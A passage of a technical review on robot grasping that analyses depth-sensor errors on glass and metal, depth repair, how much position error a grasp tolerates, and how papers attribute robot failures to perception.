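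Edges also produce false points. A stereo patch that covers both the object and the background may give a background pixel the depth of the object, or the reverse, which makes the object look wider or narrower than it is. In a time-of-flight camera, a pixel on the edge collects light from both surfaces, which can produce the in-between depths described earlier. The effect is larger when each pixel covers more of the scene. The PMD Flexx2, a small time-of-flight camera, has only about 39,000 pixels, and at a distance of 50 cm its neighbouring readings are 2 to 3 mm apart.

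### What tests of real cameras found

In a test by Rustler and colleagues, all four cameras' readings of a flat surface up to 1 m away scattered by less than 5 mm. At 2 m, the D435's readings scattered by 15 mm, close to the 13 mm the formula gives for the example camera, and were on average 37 mm too long.

The team also tested ten household objects, and recommends the D435 for tabletop work because its error stayed below 1 cm at distances up to 1 m. However, before measuring the error on these objects, the researchers aligned each point cloud with the object's true shape, correcting the alignment by hand where necessary. The object results therefore show how well a camera captures shape, and would not reveal a reading that places the whole object 10 mm too far away.

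Henrich, Weiherer and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Commercial Depth Sensor Accuracy for Medical Applications*, compared four cameras placed about 50 cm from animal tissue and a silicone kidney. They touched several hundred points on the surfaces with a tracked stylus, which had an error of about 0.6 mm, and measured the distance from each touched point to the nearest point in each camera's data. The table gives the mean error in millimetres.

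| Camera | Method | Bone | Pork belly | Silicone kidney |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zivid 2M+ 60 | Structured light | 1.20 | 1.42 | 2.21 |
| ZED 2i | Stereo with a neural network | 1.58 | 1.60 | 5.99 |
| RealSense D405 | Stereo | 7.11 | 5.45 | 4.45 |
| PMD Flexx2 | Time-of-flight | 6.97 | 6.98 | 4.68 |

The ZED 2i was nearly as accurate as the Zivid on tissue but the least accurate of the four cameras on the dark, uniform silicone, which had few visible features to match. The Zivid took more than a second per picture and left holes in the pork belly. The accuracy measure doesn't penalise holes, because the researchers discarded reference points that were far from any reading.

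The D405 is a close-range camera with a maximum range of 50 cm. When Henrich and colleagues moved it closer to the pork belly, from 50 to 33 cm, its mean error fell from 5.45 to 3.28 mm, a factor of 1.7. The stereo formula predicts a factor of 2.3, so part of the error probably came from something other than distance, such as the surface or the alignment with the reference points.

No camera is best in every test. In *Quantitative Depth Quality Assessment of RGBD Cameras At Close Range* (2019), the RealSense D415 had an error below 2 mm at 61 cm, and the ZED Mini's error was nearly twice as large. Henrich and colleagues found a newer ZED far more accurate than a RealSense, but they tested different camera models on different surfaces and used a neural network to compute the ZED's depth. A developer learns more from measuring depth error on the objects the robot will handle, at its working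 distance, than from these rankings.

### Repairing depth on glass and metal

Software can use the colour image to correct a damaged depth map. *ClearGrasp* (2019), an influential early example, finds the transparent objects in the colour image and deletes all their depth readings. Neural networks estimate which way each part of the surface faces and where the objects' edges are. The software then computes the surface that best fits these estimates and the remaining depth readings around the objects.

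Deleting the readings first reduced the mean depth error from 44 mm to 27 mm. Software can recognise a missing reading and fill it in, but it can't tell a false reading from a correct one by its value alone.

A common test is to run the same robot with raw and repaired depth. *RFTrans* (2023) did this with ClearGrasp's repair on ten glass objects. Xie and colleagues used seven bottles, a reflective box and a reflective foam board. In *Masked Depth Modeling for Spatial Perception*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested LingBot-Depth, a repair model they trained on 10 million images with depth. They trained it to fill in missing depth, using the natural holes in camera readings wherever possible. *UA-Depth* (Cao, Pan and colleagues, 2026) repaired the depth map and also estimated the uncertainty of each pixel. The table gives the share of successful grasps.

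| Test | Raw depth | Repaired depth |
|---|---|---|
| *ClearGrasp*, two-finger gripper | 12% | 72% |
| *ClearGrasp*, suction cup | 64% | 86% |
| *RFTrans*, with ClearGrasp's repair | 35% | 73% |
| Xie and colleagues | 16% | 76% |
| Tan and colleagues, three objects | 57% | 82% |
| Cao and colleagues | 54% | 77% |

Depth repair helped in every test, and most of the success rates are based on 45 to 60 attempts, so chance is unlikely to explain the larger gains. The size of the gain depends mostly on how badly the robot did with raw depth, where success ranged from 12% to 64%. With repaired depth, it ranged only from 72% to 86%. Even with the same grasp-planning network, AnyGrasp, success with raw depth was 16% in the test by Xie and colleagues and 28.6% in Yang, Zhang and colleagues' *Trans2Occ* (2026), which used different transparent objects. A published improvement of 60 percentage points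 therefore reflects the choice of objects and camera as much as the repair method.

The gains varied by object. Xie and colleagues raised successful grasps of the seven bottles from 3 to 28 out of 35, but success with the reflective box stayed at one in five. Tan and colleagues' robot could not grasp a transparent storage box with raw depth, but succeeded in 10 of 20 attempts with repaired depth. Its success with a toy car rose from 9 to 16 out of 20, a larger gain than for a steel cup or a clear cup. Repair can therefore also help with objects that are neither shiny nor transparent.

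Repaired depth is still less accurate than a good reading of an ordinary object. Cao and colleagues tested their model on a set of mostly transparent objects it had not been trained on, and measured an average error of 2.0% of the distance, which would be 16 mm at the mug's rim. On another set the error was 6.9%, or 55 mm. A version of the model that did not use its uncertainty estimates did better on that second set, and the team traced 77.5% of the gap to false sensor readings. The uncertainty estimates were meant to make the model ignore such readings, but did not do so reliably.

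Some of the remaining failures have causes other than depth errors. *RFTrans* points out that glass is smooth and often slips out of the gripper, which would happen even with a perfect depth map.

### Depth from a single image

A neural network can also estimate depth from one colour picture, using cues such as perspective and the usual size of objects. Many of these networks give only relative depth, which describes the shape of the scene but not its size or its distance in metres. This is enough to tell that the mug is in front of the bowl, but the robot needs metric depth, which is in real units, to move its gripper to the mug.

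Cao and colleagues convert one into the other with a scale s and a shift t:

metric depth = s × relative depth + t

They choose s and t to fit the pixels where the depth camera has a valid reading, then use the result to fill the holes. Suppose a network assigns 1 to the table, 0.5 to the top of a carton and 0 to the rim of a glass. The camera measures the table at 900 mm and the carton at 850 mm but gets no reading from the glass. Then s is 100 mm and t is 800 mm, so the estimated depth of the rim is 800 mm. If the reading for the carton is 10 mm too deep, s becomes 80 mm and t becomes 820 mm, so the estimate for the rim is 20 mm too deep. The error doubles because the rim lies outside the range of the two readings. To limit this effect, the version of the model trained on several datasets gives less weight to pixels where the sensor and the network disagree.

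Other networks estimate metric depth directly, so an error in scale affects the whole scene. If the estimate is 5% too large, the mug's rim appears 40 mm too deep and the target also shifts about 4 mm sideways. This error would not show up in the depth scores reported for Molmo 3, because that test accepts errors of up to 25%.

Tan and colleagues tested a single-image depth network on HAMMER, an indoor dataset with many shiny and transparent objects. Even after they corrected each estimate with the best possible scale, the average error was 8.0%, or 64 mm at the mug's distance. With the best scale and shift together, it was 5.3%. They trained the network on only one dataset to save time, so the best current models probably do better.

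Transparent objects are harder still. On the ClearGrasp dataset, the method in *TransDiff* (2025) had a root mean squared error of 32 mm with the depth camera's readings and 246 mm without them. The single-image network tested in *ClearGrasp* (2019) had an error of 270 mm. Even a damaged depth map provides a scale from the surfaces around the object.

A robot without a depth camera can also get the scale by taking pictures from several positions, if it knows how far the camera moved between them. That distance serves as a long stereo baseline. *MG-Grasp* (2026) builds metric geometry from a few colour images. With a RealSense D435i and the same model of gripper as in the mug example, it succeeded in 35 of 40 grasps in ordinary tabletop scenes and 11 of 20 with transparent objects.

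Yang and colleagues' network uses one colour image, without a depth map, to predict which cells of a three-dimensional grid contain an object. The camera stays in the same position relative to the table during training and use, which removes much of the uncertainty about scale. Each cell is about 16 mm wide, so the grid shows roughly where a flask stands and which way it points, but not exactly where its wall is.

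### Learned stereo

Learned stereo combines both approaches. A neural network matches the two pictures and uses what it has learned about shapes where matching is ambiguous, while the known baseline still provides the scale. Tan and colleagues retrained FoundationStereo, a prominent example, using their own model to supply the single-image knowledge. The retrained version's average disparity error on HAMMER was 0.17 pixels. In the example camera, an error of that size would shift the depth reading at the mug's rim by less than 4 mm, though the shift would differ in cameras whose pixels cover a different angle.

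*ExStereo* (2026) applies a faster version of this network to images from a ZED Mini and passes the resulting 3D points to π0.5, a VLA. The points on transparent bottles were visibly cleaner than those from a RealSense depth camera, though the camera and the software both differed. In three real tasks, the robot succeeded in 50 of 60 trials, compared with 16 of 60 when π0.5 received only colour images. Better depth can't account for the whole difference, because success fell to 36 of 60 when the researchers removed another component of their method.

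These networks take time to run. In *StereoPolicy* (2026), a robot that used FoundationStereo's depth to pick up and place a banana succeeded in 1 of 20 trials, while one that worked from the stereo images without computing a depth map succeeded in 16. The first robot acted late, using outdated images, so the result doesn't show that its depth was inaccurate. The delay matters much less for an open-loop robot, which needs only one depth map per grasp. The repair model by Cao and colleagues takes about 0.23 seconds per image, while motion planning on their robot takes 1.3 seconds.

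### A robot that misjudged its own hand

In most grasping tests, it is hard to separate a wrong depth reading from other causes of failure, but Gavura and Farkaš (2026) could do so fairly well in *Optimization of sim-to-real transfer in the humanoid robot NICO*. NICO has a four-fingered, child-sized hand and two fisheye cameras in its head, each with a resolution of 640 by 480 pixels. YOLO, a small detector rather than a VLM, found a plush tomato and the robot's hand in the images, and conventional stereo gave their positions.

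The robot first moved its hand roughly above the tomato. It then measured the positions of the hand and the tomato and moved the hand by the difference. It repeated this with half the difference, then a quarter, and so on until the two were within 1 cm horizontally. Then it lowered the hand and closed it. Because the same cameras measured both positions, an error that affected both equally would largely have cancelled out.

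The researchers placed the tomato at 22 positions on the table and made three attempts at each. Stereo located the hand correctly at 17 positions. At the other five, it estimated the hand to be much too far away, especially where the nearest visible background was one or two metres behind the hand. The tomato had a surface close behind it, so the errors in the two distance estimates did not cancel.

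Overall, 48 of 66 grasps succeeded. At positions where stereo had located the hand correctly, 48 of 51 attempts succeeded (94%), while all 15 attempts at the other five positions failed. The detector had found the hand in the image every time, so better detection would not have helped. Correct depth might not have raised success at those five positions to 94%, however, because they may also have been harder to reach.

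A method without visual feedback, which used a neural network to correct the arm's target position, succeeded in only 38 of 66 attempts. But it did better than visual feedback in the central area where the network had training data, with 29 successes out of 30 against 25. Adding a second depth measurement helped where the arm was poorly calibrated and did some harm where calibration was already good.

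The cameras also drifted, probably because they overheated. Their position estimates were accurate at first but worsened over about ten minutes, until the error at the far side of the table reached roughly 6 cm. Gavura and Farkaš corrected for this by moving every estimate towards a fixed point, which reduced the mean error on the table to 7.6 mm. A developer who tests a stereo camera only in the first minute after switching it on would miss this kind of drift.

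## How much position error can a grasp survive?

A grasp usually fails if a finger comes down on the object instead of beside it. The clearance on each side is half the difference between the gripper's opening and the object's width, so it is 10 mm for the mug and 22.5 mm for a box 40 mm wide.

### How often the fingers clear the object

Suppose the sideways error follows a normal distribution with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of σ. If the clearance is c, the probability that both fingers miss the object on the way down is

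P = 2Φ(c/σ) − 1

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below x. The table applies this to the mug and the box. The 19 mm in the third row is the combined pointing and calibration error calculated earlier.

| Standard deviation of the error | Mug, 10 mm clearance | Box, 22.5 mm clearance |
|---|---|---|
| 5 mm | 95% | almost 100% |
| 10 mm | 68% | 98% |
| 19 mm | 40% | 76% |
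| 30 mm | 26% | 55% |

The model covers only one direction and one kind of failure. It leaves out errors in height and in the gripper's rotation. If the box is square and the wrist is 10° off, the box takes up 46 mm between the fingers instead of 40 mm, and the clearance falls to about 19 mm.

It also ignores errors perpendicular to the direction in which the fingers close. Such an error moves the fingers away from the mug's widest part, so they press on surfaces that slope away and may squeeze the mug out. With very narrow fingertips and a friction coefficient of 0.5, the mug stays in place only if the surface slopes by less than 26.6° (the angle whose tangent is 0.5), which limits the error to 14.5 mm. If the errors in the two directions are independent and each have a standard deviation of 19 mm, the mug passes both tests only about a quarter of the time.

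The model is too strict about some large errors. With fingers 10 mm thick, an error of 15 mm brings one down on the mug's rim, but an error of 30 mm puts it inside the mug, where the gripper can pinch the wall and lift the mug by accident.

### Adding known errors

A more direct way to measure tolerance is to start with a correct position, add a known error and count the successful grasps. Sarowar and Kim (2026), in *Pose accuracy is not grasp reliability*, did this with 15,800 real images of 13 objects. For each image, software proposed 16 grasps from the depth readings. A planner simulated these grasps on a scanned model of the object in its estimated pose (position and orientation) and chose the best. The researchers then simulated the chosen grasp with the object in its true pose.

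They used the annotated pose, the same pose with random errors added, and the output of FoundationPose, a network that estimates an object's pose from a colour image, a depth map and a 3D model. The table gives the results for 2,579 test scenes. The errors in the second and fourth rows are standard deviations.

| Pose given to the planner | Passes the usual accuracy test | Successful grasps |
|---|---|---|
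| Annotated pose | – | 85.6% |
| Annotated pose with a 5° rotation error | 100% | 80.9% |
| FoundationPose | 99.7% | 79.1% |
| Annotated pose with a 5 mm error along each axis | 95.1% | 75.9% |

The random 5 mm errors lowered the grasp success rate by almost 10 percentage points, although 95% of those poses would count as correct on a benchmark. The usual accuracy test places the object's 3D model in both the estimated and the true pose, then measures the average distance between corresponding points, or between nearest points if the object is symmetric. The estimate passes if that average is below 10% of the object's diameter, which is the greatest distance between any two of its points.

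This limit grows with the object, but a gripper's clearance doesn't. The mug is 100 mm tall and 65 mm wide, so its diameter is about 119 mm even without the handle, and the limit is about 12 mm. A pure sideways shift moves every point by the same distance, so a pose that is 11 mm off sideways would pass, yet one of the fingers would hit the rim.

The simulated gripper in this study opened to 138 mm, so tight clearance was probably not the main problem. The proposed grasps came from the depth readings, so the pose error did not shift them. It affected only which grasp the planner chose, and it could make a bad grasp look good. Only 27% of the proposed grasps worked, so a poor choice was likely to fail. Sarowar and Kim recovered nearly all of the loss by having the planner allow for likely pose errors. In a system that defines grasps relative to the object's estimated pose, the same 5 mm error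 would also displace the fingers, and the loss could be larger or smaller.

In *Benchmarking the Effects of Object Pose Estimation and Reconstruction on Robotic Grasping*, Burde, Burget and Sattler (2026) tested grasps with the gripper displaced by errors in the estimated object pose. They simulated 18.9 million grasps of 21 household objects with nine grippers, including the Robotiq 2F-85. Every grasp they counted works when the pose is exact. With poses from FoundationPose, 89.9% of these grasps still worked, compared with 59.4% for MegaPose, an older estimator.

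Error in the object's 3D position predicted grasp failure well, while rotation error and error measured in the image predicted it poorly. Judging a vision system by pixel error alone is therefore risky, because a point can be exactly right in the image while its depth is several centimetres off.

Burde and colleagues also found that grasps often tolerate small errors, but that success drops sharply beyond some threshold. Other experiments show the same pattern. *Towards Accurate End-Effector Localization for UMI-Style Robotic Manipulation Teaching* (2026) replayed one successful recording of each of six simulated tasks with smooth position errors added. Success stayed near 100% until the error passed a level that differed between tasks, then fell. *Predicted Futures Are Not Enough* (2026) shifted the goal position given to a robot controller by a fixed distance in a random direction, with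 512 attempts per distance. In a cube-stacking task, success dropped most steeply between 30 and 50 mm.

A grasp is likely to have an error threshold because the fingers have limited clearance around the object. For one object and one grasp, an extra millimetre of error can make a finger hit the object instead of clearing it. Averaged over many objects and grasps with different limits, success declines gradually as error grows. A success curve from a mixed set of objects can therefore hide that the error is already too large for a particular object.

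### Object shape, object size and type of gripper

*Is Image-based Object Pose Estimation Ready to Support Grasping?* (Joyce, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) compared two grippers on 15 objects. It used a two-fingered parallel gripper and an underactuated hand, in which a single motor pulls tendons and the fingers adapt to the object's shape. The pose estimators worked from one colour image without depth. Each simulated grasp was open-loop and counted as successful if the object was still held close to its intended place 15 seconds after the lift. The table shows some of the objects, all with poses estimated by ZebraPose.

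| Object | Median position error | Parallel gripper | Underactuated hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sugar box | 6.9 mm | 92.5% | 100% |
| Cracker box | 8.8 mm | 85.6% | 100% |
| Soup can | 5.1 mm | 62.0% | 91.8% |
| Toy duck | 7.3 mm | 59.6% | 51.9% |
| Mustard bottle | 3.7 mm | 54.7% | 98.0% |
| Bleach bottle | 8.3 mm | 20.3% | 76.3% |

The cracker box had the largest median error but the second-highest success rate with the parallel gripper. The gripper dropped or missed the mustard bottle almost half the time, even though the bottle had the smallest error. Flat, parallel sides tolerate more error because the fingers meet the same surface wherever they close. On a curved bottle, a small shift or turn changes the angle at which the fingers press. The simulated bottles were rigid, however, and a real squeezable bottle might deform enough for a slightly misaligned grasp to hold.

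The median error also doesn't show how large the worst errors are. Another estimator, GDRNPP, had a slightly larger median error on the mustard bottle (4.6 mm), yet the parallel gripper succeeded 90.7% of the time using its poses. Its largest errors were smaller, with one pose in ten off by more than 7.7 mm, compared with 11.0 mm for ZebraPose. Joyce and colleagues note that such large errors can lower the parallel gripper's success rate even when the median error is competitive.

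At least 80% of the position error in their tests lay along the camera's line of sight, as expected without a depth camera. The figures therefore mostly measure tolerance to errors in distance and can't be compared directly with the mug's sideways clearance.

*Human Universal Grasping* (2026) measured how object size affects a grasp's tolerance for position error, using a simulated five-fingered hand. The researchers recorded people grasping 90 everyday objects, then replayed each grasp after shifting it by the same amount along all three axes of the wrist. Without a shift, about 90% of the grasps succeeded. A shift of 20 mm along each axis, or 35 mm in total, roughly halved the success rate for medium and large objects and cut it below 20% for small ones. For large objects, about 25% of grasps still succeeded at 30 mm per axis (52 mm in total), and none succeeded at 60 mm per axis.

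Larger objects could therefore be grasped despite larger position errors. In the clearance calculation, the wider mug is harder to grasp than the narrow box because a wide object leaves less room between the fingers of a parallel gripper. In the other directions, a large object gives the fingers more surface to land on, while a small one is easily missed. The hand also had to wrap around the object from the outside, so its limits would differ from those of a two-finger gripper even with the same shift.

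### Random noise and constant offsets

In these grasping studies, the error stayed the same throughout an attempt. An error that changes from one image to the next can do much less harm if the robot keeps taking new images. *Calf-Integrated Arms for Bimanual Quadruped Loco-Manipulation* (Pan, Ren and colleagues, 2026) simulated a four-legged robot whose front legs each carry a gripper that opens to only 40 mm. The study added zero-mean random noise to the robot's depth readings and had it try to grasp a basket 160 times at each noise level. Success stayed between 70% and 74% up to a standard deviation of 10 mm, then fell to 54% at 30 mm.

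Averaging over pixels is an obvious explanation, although stereo errors tend to affect neighbouring pixels together, so averaging reduces them less than it would reduce independent errors. The mug covers about 1,900 pixels in the overhead image. If each pixel had an independent depth error of 10 mm, the average over the mug would be off by only about 0.2 mm.

But this robot found a red marker on the basket's handle, back-projected only two opposite points on the marker's outline, and used their midpoint. Averaging two independent errors of 10 mm leaves an error of 7 mm, which is too small a reduction to explain much. Pan and colleagues instead say the errors largely cancel because the controller computes a new grasp point from every frame as the gripper approaches. If the movement in effect averaged 25 frames, the 7 mm error would shrink to 1.4 mm. This explanation is plausible, but they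 didn't test it by having the robot act on a single frame. With 160 attempts per level, the experiment could also have missed a loss of a few percentage points.

Neither kind of averaging removes a constant offset. If b is the offset, s the standard deviation of the random part, and n the number of independent readings, the typical size of the error after averaging is

√(b² + s²/n)

The next table gives the probability that the fingers clear the mug when the random part of the error is the 13.3 mm that a 10-pixel pointing error causes.

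| Constant offset | One answer from the model | Average of ten answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55% | 98% |
| 5 mm | 52% | 88% |
| 14 mm | 35% | 17% |

Averaging the model's answers helps a great deal as long as the offset is smaller than the clearance. With the 14 mm offset caused by a 1° camera tilt, averaging makes the result worse, because it also removes the random errors that would sometimes have cancelled the offset. If asking the model several times doesn't help, or makes the result worse, the calibration may be off.

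Pei, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Assembling Two Parts in One Hand*, compared random and constant errors directly, although in assembly instead of grasping. A simulated hand had to fit together two parts it was already holding. Performance stayed above 60% of the maximum even when the random error in the parts' estimated positions had a standard deviation of 30 mm. In the syringe task, a large constant offset lowered performance below that of a hand that had no vision and relied on its joint angles. Training may explain part of this difference, because the hand had practised with random noise but not with constant offsets.

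A robot can tolerate a constant offset if it has another source of information. *Seeing Through the Displaced Frame* (2026) shifted the coordinates that a real robot arm used while inserting pegs, meshing gears and fitting nuts. Without cameras, success fell from 88.9% with no shift to 34.4% when the shift had a standard deviation of 5 mm. With cameras and force sensing, it fell only from 92.2% to 83.3%. Each success rate comes from 90 attempts. Insertion leaves less room for error than most grasps, so a gripper picking up a box would tolerate the same shift better.

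Some learned systems tolerate much larger errors. In *OA-WAM* (2026), a model that receives object positions repeatedly during a task averaged 88.5% success on one group of simulated tests with errors of 1 cm and 5°, and 79.5% with errors of 5 cm and 20°. An open-loop grasp of a small object would very likely fail with a 5 cm error.

An offset can also arise because the software aims at the wrong part of the object. When Pan and colleagues replaced the red marker with a text-prompted detector and a segmentation model, the models found the basket correctly, but the centre of the detected region was 13 cm from the handle. Repeating the measurement would presumably have given nearly the same point each time, so averaging would not have brought the handle between the gripper's fingers, which open to 4 cm.

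### From the approach to the placement

The effect of a wrong estimate depends on how far the gripper gets before the error matters. If the mug is 8 mm off centre, both fingers still pass outside it. As they close, one finger touches first and pushes the mug 8 mm across the table until the other finger meets it. This corrects the error without a new measurement, but the same push can tip over a tall, light object or drive it into its neighbour.

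With a larger error, a finger lands on the rim during the descent. The collision may stop the arm, knock the mug over or push it out of reach. An error in height can instead make the fingers close above the mug, for example when the planned grasp is 25 mm below the rim and the depth reading puts the mug 30 mm too close to the camera.

Burde and colleagues sorted failed grasps into collisions, closing without contact, and slips. MegaPose's poses were less accurate than FoundationPose's and led to many more grasps that touched nothing or slipped. Even when the object's pose was exactly right, narrow grippers often collided with the object, while wide ones were more likely to let it slip.

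Simulators simplify these stages. Burde and colleagues held the object in mid-air and switched gravity on only after the gripper had closed, so the object could not topple. Sarowar and Kim stood the object on a table. They counted a grasp as failed whenever the open fingers overlapped the object or the table at the start, although a real finger might just have nudged the object aside.

*Human Universal Grasping* tracked how often each stage failed in 300 real open-loop attempts on a table and 300 around a home, with a different robot hand in each setting.

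| What went wrong | On the table | Around the home |
|---|---|---|
| The hand hit the object while closing | 42 | 57 |
| The hand hit the supporting surface | 8 | 8 |
| The object slipped during the lift | 11 | 15 |
| The robot dropped the object after lifting it | 8 | 16 |

In the remaining failures, the hand missed or reached too far before it began to close. Hitting the object was the most common failure in both settings, which is consistent with clearance being important, but the counts don't show what caused each collision. Some objects, such as a football, were too large for the hand used on the table.

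A position error can also cause a failure later in the task, long after the grasp itself has succeeded. In *VEGA*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2026) describe failures of a VLA on a real two-armed robot whose grippers open to 85 mm, as in the mug example. In one task, each arm had to pick up a carrot and put it in a bowl. The robot sometimes gripped a carrot near its base instead of its middle. The grasp held, but the carrot stuck out so far on one side that it missed the bowl or fell out. The robot completed this task in 12 of 20 trials.

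It succeeded in only 25% of attempts to put flowers into vases. In some, an off-centre grip left the stem leaning, so it couldn't enter the narrow opening. If a stem extends 200 mm below the fingers and leans by 10°, its tip is about 35 mm off to the side. Other attempts failed earlier, when the arm touched the table while reaching for a thin stem and a safety system switched off the motors. In a third task, closing a laptop, the gripper sometimes approached the screen side instead of the back and did not correct itself before time ran out.

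Wang and colleagues call the laptop failure a localisation error. They attribute the carrot and flower failures to variation in the grasp pose, not to spatial perception itself. That distinction is hard to verify because a VLA doesn't output a coordinate for the middle of the carrot.

These cases also show why the simulated success rates apply only to lifting. Sarowar and Kim count a grasp as successful if the object ends at least 5 cm above its resting height. A carrot held by its end would pass that test, so a robot that has to place objects precisely can probably tolerate less position error than one that only has to lift them.

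## What share of failed executions is traced to perception?

In a simulation, researchers can add an error of known size to the target position and count how many grasps still succeed. When a real robot fails, they usually don't know how far off the target position was, so they review recordings and logs and assign each failed trial to the component they think caused it. This process, called failure attribution, produces a count or percentage of failures for each cause.

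### Tracing a failure through the modules

Failures in a modular pipeline are fairly easy to attribute because each stage leaves an output that someone can check. Shen and colleagues tested TiPToP in 173 trials of rearranging objects and traced each of the 55 failures to one module. In 6 of them, Gemini misidentified an object or drew a wrong box. In 5, the planner found no workable plan within its time limit. Another 13 came from wrong estimates of an object's shape. The software approximates each object with a convex hull, a surface without hollows, so it fills in the inner curve of a banana. It can also make an object too small when the camera captures only part of it. Both mistakes led to collisions. In the remaining 31 failures, the robot's grasp missed the object or didn't hold it.

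By this count, the VLM caused 11% of the failures, or 3.5% of all trials. With only 55 failures, the 11% has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 5% to 22%. The VLM's task in TiPToP is also fairly easy, since it only has to draw a box around each whole object.

Localisation errors cause more of the failures in systems that need exact points. In *A Closed-Loop Multi-Agent Framework for Robust Multi-Robot Manipulation* (2026), a VLM chooses keypoints, which mark the places on objects that the robots should grasp or line up. Keypoint selection was the most common cause of the system's 48 failures, because the VLM struggled to place the points precisely. Errors in generating the robots' actions came next, and failed grasps were a small share. In TiPToP, failed grasps were the largest category. Part of the difference may come from how failures are labelled, because a gripper that closes in the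 wrong place can count as a keypoint error in one system and a grasp error in the other. But the result also fits the finding in *Point-It-Out* that VLMs locate whole objects better than parts.

The earlier systems VoxPoser (2023), OK-Robot (2024) and ReKep (2024) combine separately trained models in a similar way. ReKep's VLM selects keypoints and writes constraints on how they should move. *ZeroMimic* (Shi, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) tested ReKep on four kitchen tasks with ten trials each. A person steered the gripper into each grasp by remote control, which ruled out most grasp failures, but ReKep still failed in 30 of the 40 trials.

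Shi and colleagues trace most of these failures to wrong keypoints or to the VLM's weak spatial reasoning. When the task was to put a bag of pasta in a drawer, one keypoint lay just outside the bag's edge, so the software gave it the depth of the background. This is the edge error described earlier, on a real robot. Other failures had nothing to do with keypoints. For example, the VLM specified a tilt of only 45° to empty a bowl into a pan, which wasn't enough to pour the food out. The team had adapted ReKep's simulation code for its own robot, so the original system might have done somewhat better.

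ZeroMimic uses videos of people to learn skills such as opening cupboards, pouring and stirring. A network called VRB takes an image and a written task and predicts where to touch the object. AnyGrasp then proposes a grasp near that point, and another network controls the motion after the grasp. VRB does the same job as a VLM that has to point at a handle, although it isn't a VLM.

Shi and colleagues ran 300 trials with two real arms, and 87 failed. After checking the modules' outputs by hand, they attributed 24.1% of the failures to VRB, 31.1% to AnyGrasp and 44.8% to the later motion. Some of VRB's errors began in the segmentation model it uses, and AnyGrasp sometimes failed because of poor depth readings on small, shiny handles. Perception therefore caused at least 24% of the failures and at most 55%, depending on how many of AnyGrasp's errors came from bad depth.

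These numbers also depend on the grasp planner. With the full system, the robot grasped a drawer handle in 8 of 10 attempts and a cupboard handle in 7 of 10. When the researchers removed the planner, AnyGrasp, and sent the gripper straight to VRB's point, it succeeded in none of the 10 attempts on the drawer and 6 of 10 on the cupboard. They attribute the failures to wrong gripper orientations and imprecise contact points. A planner that searches for a grasp near VRB's point can therefore succeed even when the point is too imprecise to use directly, and the error is then not counted as a localisation failure.

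### The right pixels and the wrong distance

A system can find an object in the image and still misjudge where it is in space. *NovaPlan* (2026) generates a video of the task and uses the objects' movement in it to guide the robot. In three long tasks with ten trials each, the researchers attributed no failures to object segmentation, but depth estimation from a single camera failed 12.9% of the time and tracking the object in 3D failed 20.0% of the time.

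In *UniManip* (2026), a modular system that acts open-loop, failed grasps were the largest category of failure, at 16% of trials. The paper traces them mainly to depth measured from a single viewpoint, which was unreliable on transparent and reflective objects such as plastic bottles. The chart lists these failures under grasping, which could lead readers to blame the gripper or the grasp planner instead of perception.

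The label "grasp failure" can also cover failures that were not caused by a wrong estimate of the object's position. *How VLAs (Really) Work In Open-World Environments* (2026) sorted the failures in 500 recordings, ten for each of 50 tasks, into ten categories. Failing to grasp was again the most common, but in most of these cases there was no clear way to grasp the object until the robot moved it, so a perfect position estimate would not have helped. The paper also lists wrong estimates of depth and location as a common problem, though.

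Several other recent papers describe causes of failure without giving comparable percentages. *MotorMind* (2026), which uses general-purpose VLMs to control a robot, lists choosing the wrong object or target location as one of three main sources. The others are reasoning errors, such as deciding too early that a task is complete, and repeating motions that don't work. *Agentic Scene Policies* (2025) attributes 31 failed requests to perception and names it as an area to improve. By contrast, *MAESTRO* (2025), in which a coding agent combines robotics modules, found that its mobile robot's remaining failures came mainly from low-level execution.

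### Failures without a coordinate to check

A VLA normally does not output the target's position, so annotators have to infer the cause of a failure from what the robot does. In *Experiences from Benchmarking Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotic Manipulation*, Zhang, Qi and Zheng (2025) tested three VLAs and ACT, a smaller model that takes no instructions, on a real two-armed robot. The tasks were to clean a dish, put a sponge in a pot, unzip a bag and fold a pair of shorts. The researchers also tested two of the VLAs in simulation, on picking up and stacking cubes. They replayed videos and logs, and labelled each failure by the earliest error that led to it. The table shows the results for 180 failures.

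| Category | Share of failures |
|---|---|
| Misalignment before or during the grasp | 32% |
| Releasing or placing at the wrong time | 18% |
| Drift from the intended path, with the view blocked | 15% |
| Not following the instruction | 10% |
| Perception misalignment | 9% |
| Loss of timing between planning and motion | 6% |
| Misunderstood language | 6% |

The rows add up to 96%. The paper classes the first four as task-level failures, which make up 75%, and the other 25% as model-level failures, but the three model-level rows add up to only 21%. The missing 4 points probably belong to a fourth model-level category, breakdown in unfamiliar conditions, for which the paper gives no figure.

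Perception's share of failures should be higher than the 9% in the perception row. Zhang and colleagues write that grasp misalignments, often of less than a centimetre, arise mainly from drift in visual grounding and from noisy depth, so at least some of the 32% of failures classed as grasp misalignments should count as perception errors too. VLAs of this kind usually take only colour images. If these did, the depth errors would come from the models' own estimates of distance, not from a sensor.

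The 180 labelled failures are also a small part of the more than 2,100 real-robot failures that the published success rates imply, and the paper does not explain how the team chose them. A sample with more of ACT's failures would give different percentages, because the models failed in different ways. ACT mostly drifted off course or made unstable attempts to grasp again, while π0, the most successful of the VLAs, sometimes put objects down in the wrong place.

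Another small breakdown, in *ProgVLA* (2026), covers 32 failed trials on a real robot. More than half of the failures had little to do with finding the target. In 10 trials, another object blocked the arm, as when a green cup stood in the way of the red cup the robot had to move. In 8 more, the gripper did not open before time ran out.

### The right object, but no grasp

Some researchers add a separate stage that picks out the target for the VLA, so they can check whether the robot failed even though the right object was picked out. *Bring My Cup! Personalizing Vision-Language-Action Models with Visual Attentive Prompting* (Lee, Mo and Han, 2026) describes such a stage for requests like "bring my cup" when there are several similar cups. The software compares the objects in the camera image with about five photographs of the user's cup, tints the best match, and changes the instruction to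 something like "bring the red cup".

In simulated tests with one camera, the software had highlighted the right object in 86.9% of one robot's failures and 78.6% of another's. Lee and colleagues call these control failures. With three cameras, control failures made up only 40.8% of failures in simulation and 49.1% on a real robot. In the rest, the software had highlighted different look-alike objects in different camera views because it handled each view separately.

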